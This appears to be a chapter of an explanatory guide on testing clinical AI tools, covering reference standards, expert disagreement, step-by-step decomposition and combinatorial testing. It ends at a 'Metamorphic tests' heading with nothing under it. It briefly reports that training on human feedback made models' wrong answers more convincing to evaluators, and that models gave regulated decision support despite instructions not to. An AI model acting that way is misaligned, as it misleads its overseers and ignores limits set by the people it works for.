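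Evaluators still need to weigh the harm that each type of error causes. In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, an AI model and 167 technicians analysed 14,606 recordings, and panels of cardiologists judged a random sample of 5,235 rhythm events. The model caught 98.6% of critical arrhythmias and the technicians 80.3%, but the model raised more false alarms, 12 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 5. The higher sensitivity is worth the extra false alarms if each one takes a physician two minutes, but less so if they put patients on unnecessary drugs. The panels judged only events that the model or the technicians had picked out, so the sample excluded arrhythmias that both missed, and the true sensitivities may be lower.

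Extracting a drug dose is simple when the text states one dose clearly. Two readers will agree about "amlodipine 5 mg once daily", but they may not agree about "amlodipine 5 mg, increase to 10 mg if pressure still high", or about a clinic letter and a discharge note that give different doses. The vendor has to state which dose the tool should return. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) worked with seven cancer research teams who wanted to use a language model to extract facts from patients' notes. Of 14 extraction tasks, the teams could specify only two without substantial rework. The clinicians knew which notes to trust, which dates mattered and how to reconcile conflicting sources, but they struggled to put this knowledge into instructions.

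A tool can perform poorly on a bounded task. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports on extracting information from records of thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from an artery after a stroke. Four models had hallucination rates (rates of stating things that the source doesn't support) of 23–25%, and nearly half of these errors concerned which side of the body the vessel was on. Testing still works for such a task because anyone with the original report can see each mistake.

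A doctor can check each statement in a consultation summary against the recording, but there is no single correct summary. Testers therefore often use ratings. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, AI summaries averaged 4.52 out of 5 for correctness, and physicians' summaries averaged 4.90. About 9% of the ratings for the AI's summaries were 3s, and a 3 could mean either a muddled date or a wrong drug.

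Advising any patient on any symptom meets none of the conditions for a bounded, checkable task. "My chest feels tight" could come from someone with a strained muscle, a panic attack or a heart attack, and the best reply may be another question. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral, and that the service lacks real safeguards against large-scale use for other purposes. They want the FDA to regulate it as a medical device. Testers could still examine a narrow part of such a service, such as whether it tells people who describe signs of a stroke to call an ambulance. A good result would support only that use.

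### Can a prompt make a general-purpose model bounded?

Many vendors build clinical tools on general-purpose language models, which can attempt almost any task in text. A vendor can tell the model to do only one job by adding a prompt, a written instruction sent with every request. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes one such bedside system. Its prompt tells the model never to state a diagnosis and to answer in exactly three sentences, with a fourth if the patient's drugs interact dangerously.

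Such a restriction is only text that the model processes along with the patient's data, and the output may not comply. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that two popular models readily gave the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates as a medical device. According to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, the models did so even when told not to, most often in simulated emergencies. Newer models may follow instructions more closely, but a vendor would have to show this for the particular model and prompt, and a lapse could matter most in an emergency.

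A prompt also leaves the model to judge which cases are beyond its ability. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) made 200 test cases from 50 synthetic patients by revealing a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the evidence about each. Their prompt let the model give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of evidence, or hand the case to a clinician. They ran three current models on the same cases, and in 137 of them the models did not all choose the same action. Even when all the evidence had been revealed, Qwen asked for more in half the cases, Gemini in 6% and GPT in 2%. A vendor who replaced one model with another but kept the prompt would therefore change which patients the tool handled by itself.

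Software around the model can enforce a restriction. For the renewal tool, an ordinary program could accept only requests for drugs on an approved list, and pass on the model's output only if it was exactly "renew" or "send to a clinician". Anything else would go to a clinician. Engineers can read these rules and test them directly, and the rules hold whatever the model produces. This works much less well for free text. A program could count the sentences in the bedside system's answer, but it could not reliably tell whether any of them amounted to a diagnosis.

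The software limits the task but doesn't make the answers right, since it lets a wrong "renew" through as easily as a correct one. The vendor also can't rely on the model's results in neighbouring tasks. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 5,000 medical test items. Specialist medical models did better at diagnosis, general models did better at decision support and dialogue, and all of them had difficulty predicting the length of a hospital stay. Performance also varies by task within one disease. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, a review of 11 studies, found that language models were rated highest for educating patients and extracting information, and lowest for diagnosis and choosing treatment. The review also cites evidence that models gave detailed responses to fabricated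 clinical inputs in up to 82% of cases, which is a reason not to use a model to check whether its own inputs are in scope.

### The oracle problem and the reference standard

Software testers use something similar to a reference standard, called a "test oracle", which is a procedure for telling a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. The difficulty of finding one is called the "oracle problem". In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the correct output is too difficult in practice.

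*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) surveys oracles, the means by which testers decide whether a program's output is correct. A formal specification may define the correct output. Testers may also derive an oracle from an earlier version of the program, or from metamorphic tests, which check whether the output changes as it should when they alter the input. Some failures, such as a crash, are obvious without any specification. When none of these is enough, a person has to judge the output, as is usual in medicine.

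Barr and colleagues compare every oracle with an ideal "ground truth" that always gives the right answer, but that nobody can know except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if every output it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct output. In general, an oracle can't be both. A physician acting as the oracle is unsound if she approves an unsafe renewal, and incomplete if she rejects a safe one because she would have picked a different drug.

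A laboratory result is a useful reference standard because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the record. If a tool estimates potassium from an ECG, testers can check the estimate against a blood test taken at the same time. But a potassium level alone isn't enough to decide whether to renew a prescription, because that decision also depends on the drug, the dose and the patient's kidney function. Doctors also tend to order tests for patients they are already worried about, so a sample of tested patients may leave out many of the people the tool will serve.

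A later outcome is closer to what patients care about. The hospital could count admissions for dangerously high potassium in the 90 days after each renewal. But most unsafe renewals would do no harm in that time, and some patients would become ill after a reasonable renewal. Outcomes also depend on treatment, as when intensive care made pneumonia look less dangerous for asthmatic patients.

An expert panel can judge every record at once, using only the information the tool had. Its verdict is still an opinion, though, and the tool may influence it. Konrad and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model on human feedback made its incorrect answers more convincing to the people evaluating them. Panel members should therefore record their own answers before they see the tool's. For prescription renewals, a panel is probably the best main standard, with later outcomes used to check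 whether the panel is too lenient. Using a second model as the judge is by far the cheapest option, but that model then needs its own reference standard.

### How disagreement among experts limits a score

*A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes a neural network that sorted ECG recordings into 12 rhythm classes. The developers scored it with F1, a kind of average of sensitivity and the share of positive calls that are correct, where 1 is perfect. Measured against a committee of cardiologists, the network scored 0.837 and the average individual cardiologist 0.780. Some of the average cardiologist's shortfall from a perfect score must be mistakes and some must come from recordings that competent readers interpret differently, but F1 doesn't separate the two. The network agreed with the committee more often than the average cardiologist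 did, which isn't quite the same as being right more often. The review also cautions that the figures come from an internal test set and have no confidence intervals.

The renewal example shows how much the handling of disagreement can matter. Suppose the two physicians first read the 1,000 records separately. They agreed that 150 requests needed review and 750 were safe, and they disagreed about the other 100. After discussion, they counted half of the disputed requests as needing review, which produced the 200 and 800 in the earlier table. The hospital could instead have treated all the disputed requests as needing review, or all of them as safe. The figures below keep the tool's answers the same under each approach. They assume that the tool stopped all 150 requests that both physicians initially said needed review, and 60 of the 100 disputed ones, including 40 of the 50 that the physicians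 finally counted as needing review.

| Treatment of the 100 disputed requests | Requests needing review | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physicians discuss and settle each one | 200 | 95% (190 of 200) | 90% (720 of 800) |
| All count as needing review | 250 | 84% (210 of 250) | 92% (690 of 750) |
| All count as safe | 150 | 100% (150 of 150) | 86% (730 of 850) |

A vendor could honestly report a sensitivity of 84%, 95% or 100% for the same tool on the same records, depending on the rule for scoring records on which the physicians disagreed. The hospital should therefore ask for that rule along with the result, and for separate scores on disputed and undisputed records. Missing ten unsafe renewals is more alarming if both physicians would have stopped them than if the physicians disagreed.

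The two physicians agreed on 90% of the records. Because each sent 20% of requests for review, they would have agreed on 68% by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they reached, is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. If the hospital scored one physician as though she were the tool, with her colleague's answers as the reference, her sensitivity would be only 75%, because she sent for review 150 of the 200 requests that her colleague did.

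Errors in the reference standard also limit what a score can show. If the settled answers are wrong for 5% of records, a perfect tool scores 95%. A tool that is right 95% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the panel's, scores about 90.5% (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). A tool that had learned to copy the panel, including its mistakes, could score 100%. When scores are near 95%, a small gain may mean only that the tool has learned to reproduce the panel's mistakes.

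### Doctors checking AI-written consultation notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, made a largely unbounded task, writing notes from consultation transcripts, easier to check by breaking the notes into sentences. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly from a public set of mock primary-care consultations, and produced 450 notes, nearly all with GPT-4, a 2023 model. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note. A sentence in the note was a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. A sentence in the transcript was an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. The doctors marked an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

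| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

The percentages look small because they are calculated per sentence. Across the 450 notes, the same counts average about one major hallucination for every five notes and two major omissions for every three notes. Hallucinations were rarer than omissions but more often serious. Negations, in which the note contradicted a clinically relevant fact, made up 30% of all hallucinations and would be hard to spot for a reader who wasn't at the consultation.

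When the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided. The article doesn't report how often this happened, so it's unclear how much of the 1.47% or the 3.45% depends on one person's judgement. The omission rate is probably the less certain figure, because whether a transcript supports a sentence is usually a matter of fact, but whether a missing remark was clinically relevant depends on who will read the note and why. Asgari and colleagues say that the best omission rate depends on context. What a consultation summary includes is therefore close to checkable, but what it omits is much less so.

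The error rates also depended heavily on the prompt. Over 25 notes, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10 between two versions of the prompt. Another version, which had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, produced 25 major hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues report that notes from their best versions had fewer errors than earlier research had found in notes written by people. But they refined the prompts on largely the same transcripts that they used for scoring, so the best results need confirming on new consultations. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the study's starting prompts.

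*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, of which only two tested on external data and only one analysed the risk to patients. The rates probably vary so widely because the studies used different definitions and source documents as well as different models, so a hospital can't apply one study's figure to another product.

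### Using a second model as judge

Having two doctors read every sentence is expensive. Asgari and colleagues suggest that a language model could eventually do most of the scoring, while clinicians check a sample of its scores. Older automatic scores, such as ROUGE, mainly measure how much a summary's wording overlaps with an expert's. They can be low for a good summary that uses different words, and they barely change when "no" is dropped from "no chest pain". A language model can do better because it can compare meanings, but it also makes mistakes, which matter most when real errors are rare.

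Suppose a judge reads 10,000 sentences, of which 147 are hallucinations, the rate that Asgari and colleagues found. If it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound sentences, it will flag about 132 hallucinations and 493 sound sentences. The apparent hallucination rate will be 6.3%, more than four times the true one. Clinicians can remove the false alarms by reviewing the flagged sentences, but the 15 missed hallucinations are harder to find among some 9,375 unflagged sentences. If clinicians reread 500 of those at random, they should expect to find fewer than one hallucination, and they might conclude that the judge misses nothing.

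A better check is to insert known errors into notes and count how many the judge catches. Asgari and colleagues similarly gave a model a note with deliberate hallucinations and omissions to see how well a revision step would repair it. Inserted errors are informative only if they resemble the tool's real errors, so clinicians still have to read enough of the tool's ordinary output to know what those are.

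## Testing a tool step by step

Scoring a consultation note sentence by sentence makes a tool's output easier to check. A vendor can also divide the task itself, which is called decomposition. For example, one part of the tool finds the potassium result, another compares it with a limit, and testers score each part. Decomposition works when each step has a recorded output, a stated input requirement, and its own reference standard.

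The hypothetical design below uses five steps to renew a prescription for lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium. The accuracy given for each step is its accuracy when tested on correct inputs.

| Step | Required input | Recorded output | Reference standard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the drug | The request and the medication list | Name, dose and frequency | A pharmacist's reading | 99% |
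| 2. Find the latest blood pressure | The patient's record | Reading and date | A nurse's reading | 98% |
| 3. Find the latest potassium and kidney results | The patient's record | Values, units and dates | The laboratory's database | 97% |
| 4. Compare the values with the limits | Outputs of steps 1 to 3 | A list of breached limits | The hospital's written limits | 99% |
| 5. Recommend | Outputs of steps 1 to 4 | "Renew" or "send to a clinician" | Two physicians who see the same outputs | 98% |

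### Locating an error

Suppose the tool renews lisinopril for a patient whose potassium is 6.1, which is dangerously high. If the hospital sees only the final answer, it knows that the tool failed but not where. The recorded outputs might show that step 3 reported a potassium of 4.1, taken from an older test. An engineer can replace 4.1 with 6.1 and rerun steps 4 and 5. If the tool now refers the patient, the mistake in step 3 was enough to cause the wrong answer. If it still renews the prescription, there is also a fault in step 4 or 5.

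Each step can remain a black box, because nobody has to know how the model in step 3 read the record. But the hospital needs the recorded output of each step, and a vendor may show its customers only the final answer.

A program can also enforce the input requirements before a step runs. Laboratories already do something similar in flow cytometry, which identifies cells by passing them through a laser beam. *Machine Learning Methods in Clinical Flow Cytometry* (Spies, Rangel and colleagues, 2025) describes automated checks that look for fluid faults and remove debris before the data reach a model. In the renewal tool, a similar check could stop a potassium value without a date.

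A language model that writes out its reasoning does not necessarily offer the same benefits. It might list the drug, the blood pressure and the potassium result, and then answer "renew", but its input still includes the whole record when it produces the answer. The answer may therefore depend on something missing from the list or contradict the list, and correcting a wrong value in the list might not change the answer. Written reasoning counts as decomposition only if the later steps depend on the recorded outputs alone. The vendor can ensure this by running each step separately and withholding the original record from steps 4 and 5.

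Some systems with separate steps don't meet this condition. Ye, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning*, used four language-model steps to estimate the severity of depression from an interview. The first step listed symptoms, the second retrieved psychiatric criteria, and the third predicted a score from 0 to 24 on a standard questionnaire. The fourth checked the reasoning against the original transcript and may catch earlier mistakes, so a correct final score doesn't show that the symptom list was correct.

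Ye and colleagues measured each step's contribution by removing it. The average error was 5.02 points with all four steps, 5.31 without the symptom list, 5.24 without the final check, and 5.35 with a single prompt that did the whole job. These comparisons suggest that the steps help a little, but they don't give the accuracy of any step. Measuring the first step's accuracy would require a reference list of each patient's symptoms. The final test was small, with 37 interviews, and an error of five points is as wide as a severity band on the questionnaire.

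### How errors add up over five steps

If errors in the five renewal steps are independent, a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The share of cases with no error is then the product of the accuracies:

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.913

Although every step is at least 97% accurate, about 8.7% of cases contain at least one error.

Errors at different steps are often not independent, because a long record full of scanned letters is hard for every step that has to read it. The hospital can still set an upper limit on the chance that at least one step makes an error by adding the error rates: 1% + 2% + 3% + 1% + 2% = 9%.

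This is because every case that contains an error has a first step that went wrong. All the earlier steps were right, so this step had correct inputs and would have made the same mistake in its own test. Every case with an error therefore appears at least once among the failures in the step tests, which add up to 9% of cases. The first mistake may also cause errors in later steps, but these don't increase the number of faulty cases.

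The argument holds only if the testers gave each step correct inputs from the same patient population that the whole tool will handle. If they tested step 3 on tidy records from one clinic and step 5 on records from another, the sum of the steps' error rates does not put a limit on the whole tool's error rate. Each step must also behave in use as it did in the test, so a model that gives different answers to the same input needs to be run several times on each test input.

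When several steps fail on the same patients, fewer cases contain an error. In the extreme case, the other steps fail only on patients for whom step 3 also fails, and the share of cases with an error falls to 3%. The overall figure then looks better, but the tool is consistently unreliable for that 3%, who may well be the sickest patients with the longest records.

Overlapping errors matter more when one step is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the vendor adds a second model that rereads the laboratory results, and it is also wrong for 3% of patients. If the two models' errors are independent, both are wrong for about 9 patients in 10,000, but if they fail on the same scanned letters, both are wrong for 300. A vendor who multiplies the two error rates without checking for overlap could therefore underestimate how often both models are wrong by a factor of more than 30.

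An error in one step doesn't always produce a wrong answer, because a later step may mask it. If step 3 reads a potassium of 6.4 as 6.1, the tool still refers the patient because both values are above the limit. The share of wrong final answers may therefore be well below 9%. But a masked error can start producing wrong answers when another step changes. If step 5 refers every borderline case, it will hide many misreadings. If the vendor later makes step 5 less cautious to reduce unnecessary referrals, some of those misreadings will lead to unsafe renewals.

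### Why steps that pass alone can fail together

The 9% limit applies only to mistakes as each step's reference standard defines them. A chain can also produce a wrong answer even when every step has passed its test.

One cause is imperfect input. Testers gave step 4 complete sets of results, but in use, step 3 sometimes finds no potassium result and leaves the field blank. If step 4 treats a blank as "no limit breached", the patient gets a renewal without a potassium check. Older automated dialogue systems had a similar weakness. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (Zhi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how these systems passed a patient's words through separate modules for understanding language, tracking the conversation and choosing an action, and a failure in one module spread to those after it.

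Two steps may also use the same term differently. Step 3 might report the date staff filed a result, while step 4 treats it as the date of the blood test. A fourteen-month-old result from another hospital, filed last week, would then pass a twelve-month limit, even though step 3 reported the filing date correctly and step 4 did the comparison correctly.

The requirements can also be incomplete. None of the five steps checks for other new medicines. If a specialist started the patient on spironolactone last week, combining it with lisinopril could raise the patient's potassium to a dangerous level, even though last month's result was normal. The tool would still renew the lisinopril prescription, and all five steps would have met their requirements.

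The hospital therefore needs an end-to-end test, which runs the whole chain from the first input to the final output. The physicians who set the right answers should read the original records. If they saw only the outputs of steps 1 to 4, they would miss the spironolactone too.

The two kinds of test are more informative together. If the tool gives the wrong final answer in 14% of cases, errors in the separate steps can account for at most 9 percentage points. The rest must come from sampling chance, the connections between steps, missing requirements, or differences between the patients in the two tests. An end-to-end test alone would give the 14% without showing where to look, and it would miss the masked errors.

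### A map between the scan and the diagnosis

In an early and influential example, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) built a system to read optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The researchers, mainly from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, described the system in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*.

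The system had two neural networks. The segmentation network turned the scan into a map that labelled each region as one of 15 classes, including types of tissue and signs of disease such as abnormal fluid. The classification network used this map to produce probabilities for each diagnosis and for how urgently the patient needed a referral. Some scans are ambiguous, so the segmentation network produced several possible maps of the same scan, and De Fauw and colleagues ran the classification network on them.

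Dividing the task also reduced the expert labour needed for training. Marking tissue by hand is slow, and only the first network needed it. That network learned from 877 scans, with tissue marked in only some of the slices. The second network learned from the diagnosis and the right referral for each scan. De Fauw and colleagues reported that, after training on 14,884 scans, the system made referral recommendations that matched or exceeded those of experts.

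An eye specialist can compare the map with the scan to see which network made a mistake. If the map leaves out a pocket of fluid, the first network made the mistake. If the map is right and the referral is wrong, the second network did. An image that only highlighted the influential parts of the scan wouldn't separate these two cases. The map doesn't explain how either network reached its output, so DeepMind overstated what it offers by presenting it as a way for clinicians to gain insight into the system's "thinking".

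The division was also useful when the researchers changed scanners. Images from another manufacturer's machine look different, but a map of the same eye should look the same. The researchers could therefore retrain the segmentation network without changing the classification network. Alan Karthikesalingam of DeepMind told Engadget (2018) that the retraining took only about 100 images.

Even if only the first part is retrained, a hospital still needs to test the whole tool, because the new maps might contain small but consistent differences that look unimportant to a person but change the second network's answers. De Fauw and colleagues checked the final result and found that referral accuracy held up on the second type of scanner.

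The 2018 results came from existing scans, and Karthikesalingam expected clinical trials, regulatory approval and further refinement to take another three to five years. *Validation and clinical applicability of whole volume automated segmentation of optical coherence tomography* later examined the mapping step by itself, evaluating a model's maps of four important disease features in 173 Moorfields patients, using scans from two common devices. Such a test can find errors in the size of a fluid pocket that don't affect the referral score because the patient needs an urgent appointment either way.

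### Thirteen questions about one patient

Steps can also run side by side. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance*, Unlu, Shin and colleagues (2024) built a tool called RECTIFIER to find patients for a heart-failure trial at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. The trial had 23 entry criteria. Ten could be checked using ordinary database fields, and the other 13 required reading the patient's notes.

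RECTIFIER turned the 13 criteria into separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient had symptoms of heart failure or was receiving chemotherapy. Patients had an average of 120 notes from the previous two years, so the tool first divided the notes into passages. For each question, a search step picked the three passages closest to it in meaning, and GPT-4 answered from those. The tool kept no memory of earlier questions, so one answer couldn't influence the next. A patient was eligible if the answer was "yes" to heart failure and "no" to every reason for exclusion.

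The researchers wrote the questions using 100 patients, refined them on another 282, and tested the final versions on 1,894 more. One expert clinician reviewed the charts without seeing the other answers to provide the reference standard. The table gives accuracy for some of the questions and for the overall decision.

| Question | Patients with the answer "yes" | Study staff | RECTIFIER |
|---|---|---|---|
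| Symptomatic heart failure | 1,374 of 1,654 | 91.7% | 97.9% |
| Active chemotherapy | 72 of 1,469 | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Severe aortic valve disease | 25 of 1,482 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Pregnant or breastfeeding | 1 of 1,418 | 100% | 100% |
| Eligible overall | 1,162 of 1,509 | 89.1% | 92.7% |

RECTIFIER's accuracy on the 13 questions ranged from 97.9% to 100%. For the overall decision, its sensitivity was 92.3% and its specificity 93.9%, compared with 90.1% and 83.6% for the staff. Some of the near-perfect scores mean little. For example, only one patient was pregnant or breastfeeding, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 99.9% on that question.

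RECTIFIER's error rates on the 13 questions add up to about 4.6%, but its overall error rate was higher, at 7.3%. This doesn't contradict the rule about adding error rates, because the researchers scored different questions on different groups of patients. The staff stopped reading a chart once they found one reason to exclude the patient, and the expert answered only the questions the staff had answered.

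The step tests seem to have missed some of RECTIFIER's errors. Based on the published percentages, RECTIFIER gave roughly 70 wrong answers to the questions that the expert had scored, but it misjudged about 110 patients overall. Even if every wrong answer had affected a different patient, some 40 misjudged patients would remain unexplained. RECTIFIER probably also gave wrong answers to questions for which there was no expert answer, and these changed the overall decision without lowering the score for any step.

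Asking the questions separately still helped. When Unlu and colleagues combined them into two prompts, one for inclusion and one for all the exclusions, sensitivity fell to 73.7% and specificity to 77.9%. The cost also fell, from 10 cents a patient to 2. The search step may partly explain the drop in accuracy, since three passages are unlikely to contain the answers to twelve different questions. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* gives another reason to keep questions short. It compared three language models with human reviewers, and the models and reviewers disagreed more often on longer criteria.

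The recorded passages also helped the developers trace mistakes. With very short passages, for instance, the search could miss a note that a patient had stopped taking a drug. GPT-4 could then answer wrongly even if it read its passages correctly, so the remedy was longer passages.

### Testing RECTIFIER in a working trial

The researchers then tested RECTIFIER in the hospital group's actual recruitment. They randomly assigned 4,476 patients to manual or AI-assisted screening, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. In the AI group, staff briefly reviewed the charts of patients whom RECTIFIER had classed as eligible. Callers then invited eligible patients from both groups without knowing which method had found them.

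AI-assisted screening identified 458 eligible patients and manual screening identified 284, according to Mass General Brigham. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports these as 20.4% and 12.7% of their respective groups. The main measure was the time to establish eligibility, and the AI-assisted process found eligible patients at 1.78 times the manual rate. The heart-failure trial enrolled 35 patients from the AI group and 19 from the manual group.

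This is good evidence that the whole process, including the staff, finds patients faster, but much weaker evidence about accuracy. Both groups had a fixed period for screening, so part of the difference probably comes from how many charts the staff could review. Staff in the AI group also reviewed only the patients whom RECTIFIER had accepted, so they could not catch eligible patients it had wrongly rejected. The earlier study had found about 89 such patients among 1,162. An unsafe prescription is a greater harm than losing a place in a trial, so a renewal tool would need a check on the cases that no clinician sees.

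### Leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code

Some steps don't need a model. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes PROVE, a system that looks for inconsistencies in the tables of clinical trial reports. A language model can help PROVE interpret the wording of a table, such as by recognising when two differently worded rows report the same thing. Ordinary code does all the calculations. If a table reports 12 of 80 patients as 16%, the code calculates 15% and flags the cell.

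Lu and colleagues generated ten sets of reports for an imaginary lung-cancer trial and inserted 15 errors into a copy of each. When the tables used exactly the labels the code was written to match, PROVE found every error without a language model. After the researchers reworded the labels, code that needed an exact match found 53% of the errors on average, and a version that allowed small spelling differences found 59%. With a language model to interpret the labels, PROVE found all but one error (99%) and raised no false alarms. The calculations were the same in every version, so the gain came entirely from reading the labels correctly.

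Seven statisticians each searched one set by hand and found 47% of the errors on average. They had at most about an hour, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a full manual review would find.

The 99% applies only to the kinds of error that PROVE's rules covered, because Lu and colleagues inserted no others. The test therefore could not show how many errors of other kinds a real report might contain. They also had no reference standard for the labelling step and judged it by whether the code then found the error, so a wrong label that did not affect any check would have gone unnoticed.

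The renewal tool could be divided in the same way. A model would still read the notes, but ordinary code would compare the potassium result with the limit in step 4. Engineers can test that code just below, at and just above each limit. If this removed step 4's errors, the five steps could contribute errors in at most 8% of cases, down from 9%. The remaining risk would lie mainly in the steps that read the record, because the code could still give a wrong result if it received the wrong potassium value.

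## Choosing inputs that cover the intended use

A tool can do well on average and still fail a particular group of patients, because a small group barely affects the average. The renewal tool in the earlier example answered 910 of 1,000 requests correctly. Suppose 20 of those requests came from patients with severe kidney disease, and the tool got 10 of them wrong. Its accuracy on the other 980 requests would be 91.8% (900 correct), so including the patients most at risk would lower its overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 91%.

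A random sample may also miss a group altogether. If one request in 1,000 comes from a patient with severe kidney disease and no recent potassium result, a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of including no such request (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Testers therefore need to choose some inputs deliberately.

Choosing test records deliberately distorts the overall average, so testers have to correct for it. If half of the test records came from patients with severe kidney disease, the tool would score about 71%. To estimate its accuracy in use, testers weight each group's result by its share of real requests: 2% × 50% + 98% × 91.8% ≈ 91%. They should also report the 50% accuracy for patients with severe kidney disease.

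### Input classes and thresholds

Software testers often group inputs that they expect a program to treat alike, then test examples from each group. Suppose the hospital's rules forbid one blood-pressure drug when a patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, is below 30. The groups might be values below 30, values of 30 or more, missing values, and impossible values such as −5.

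Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of classes. If a programmer types "30 or below" instead of "below 30", the program will be right at 29 and 31 but wrong at 30, so testers should try all three. They should also try 29.6, because a program that rounds before comparing would treat it as 30 and allow the drug.

With ordinary code, a few such tests can be enough. The same line of code compares every patient's eGFR with 30, so a program that correctly stops the drug at 29 will also stop it at 12. A learned model may have no such line, and might switch from "renew" to "send to a clinician" at 34 for one patient and at 27 for another, depending on their ages, their other drugs or even the phrasing of a note. It is therefore much less safe to assume that a model treats all members of a class alike, so testers need many records from each class.

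To measure how closely a model follows the rule, testers could take 100 records in which only the eGFR could make renewal unsafe, set that value to 25, 29, 30, 31 and 35 in turn, and count the referrals at each value. A model that followed the rule would refer all 100 patients at 29 and none at 30. If referrals rose gradually from 10 patients at an eGFR of 35 to 90 patients at 25, the model would have learned only a rough version of the rule, and the vendor should move the comparison into ordinary code. The testers must keep each record consistent, because a record with "kidney function normal" in its notes and an eGFR of 25 tests how the tool handles contradictions.

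### Combining factors

Some failures appear only when several conditions occur together. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a failure that occurred when an altitude setting was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Testing each condition separately could have missed it.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five factors with four values each give 1,024 combinations. Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from different factors appear together in at least one test. For the renewal tool, 16 tests are enough.

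| Drug | Age | eGFR | Potassium | Last blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisinopril | 18–39 | Below 30 | Low | Low |
| Lisinopril | 40–64 | 30–44 | Normal | Normal |
| Lisinopril | 65–79 | 45–59 | High | High |
| Lisinopril | 80 or over | 60 or above | Missing | Missing |
| Losartan | 18–39 | 30–44 | High | Missing |
| Losartan | 40–64 | Below 30 | Missing | High |
| Losartan | 65–79 | 60 or above | Low | Normal |
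| Losartan | 80 or over | 45–59 | Normal | Low |
| Amlodipine | 18–39 | 45–59 | Missing | Normal |
| Amlodipine | 40–64 | 60 or above | High | Low |
| Amlodipine | 65–79 | Below 30 | Normal | Missing |
| Amlodipine | 80 or over | 30–44 | Low | High |
| Metoprolol | 18–39 | 60 or above | Normal | High |
| Metoprolol | 40–64 | 45–59 | Low | Missing |
| Metoprolol | 65–79 | 30–44 | Missing | Low |
| Metoprolol | 80 or over | Below 30 | High | Normal |

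In any two columns, each of the 16 possible pairs of values appears in exactly one row. But suppose the tool wrongly renews lisinopril when the eGFR is below 30 and the potassium result is missing. The table combines that eGFR with a missing potassium result only for losartan, so these tests would not reveal the failure. Any three factors have 64 possible combinations of values, and the table includes 16 of them, so it has a one-in-four chance of including a particular one. Covering every three-way combination would take at least 64 tests.

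The table can also hide failures that depend on a single value. The first patient has poor kidney function, low potassium and low blood pressure. If the tool refers her, the testers can't tell whether it responded to all three problems or just one, so they also need records that each have only one problem.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports how many conditions combined to trigger failures in real software. In one NASA application, single values triggered 67% of failures. Testing all pairs of values would have caught 93%, and testing all combinations of three would have caught 98%. The guide warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more, and is not sufficient for critical software. In medical devices, failures involved one to four conditions, according to NIST's *Our Research Program*.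 LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a failure that required four: a patient-requested dose, 31 days elapsed, an unchanged pump time and a charged battery.

These findings are about code that people wrote, where a fault usually appears whenever its conditions occur, so one test with the right combination can find it. A learned model may fail on only a third of the records with a given combination, and the failures may depend on features missing from the table, such as the layout of a scanned letter. For a learned model, the 16 rows are better used as a list of the kinds of record to collect, with many examples of each.

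### Metamorphic tests

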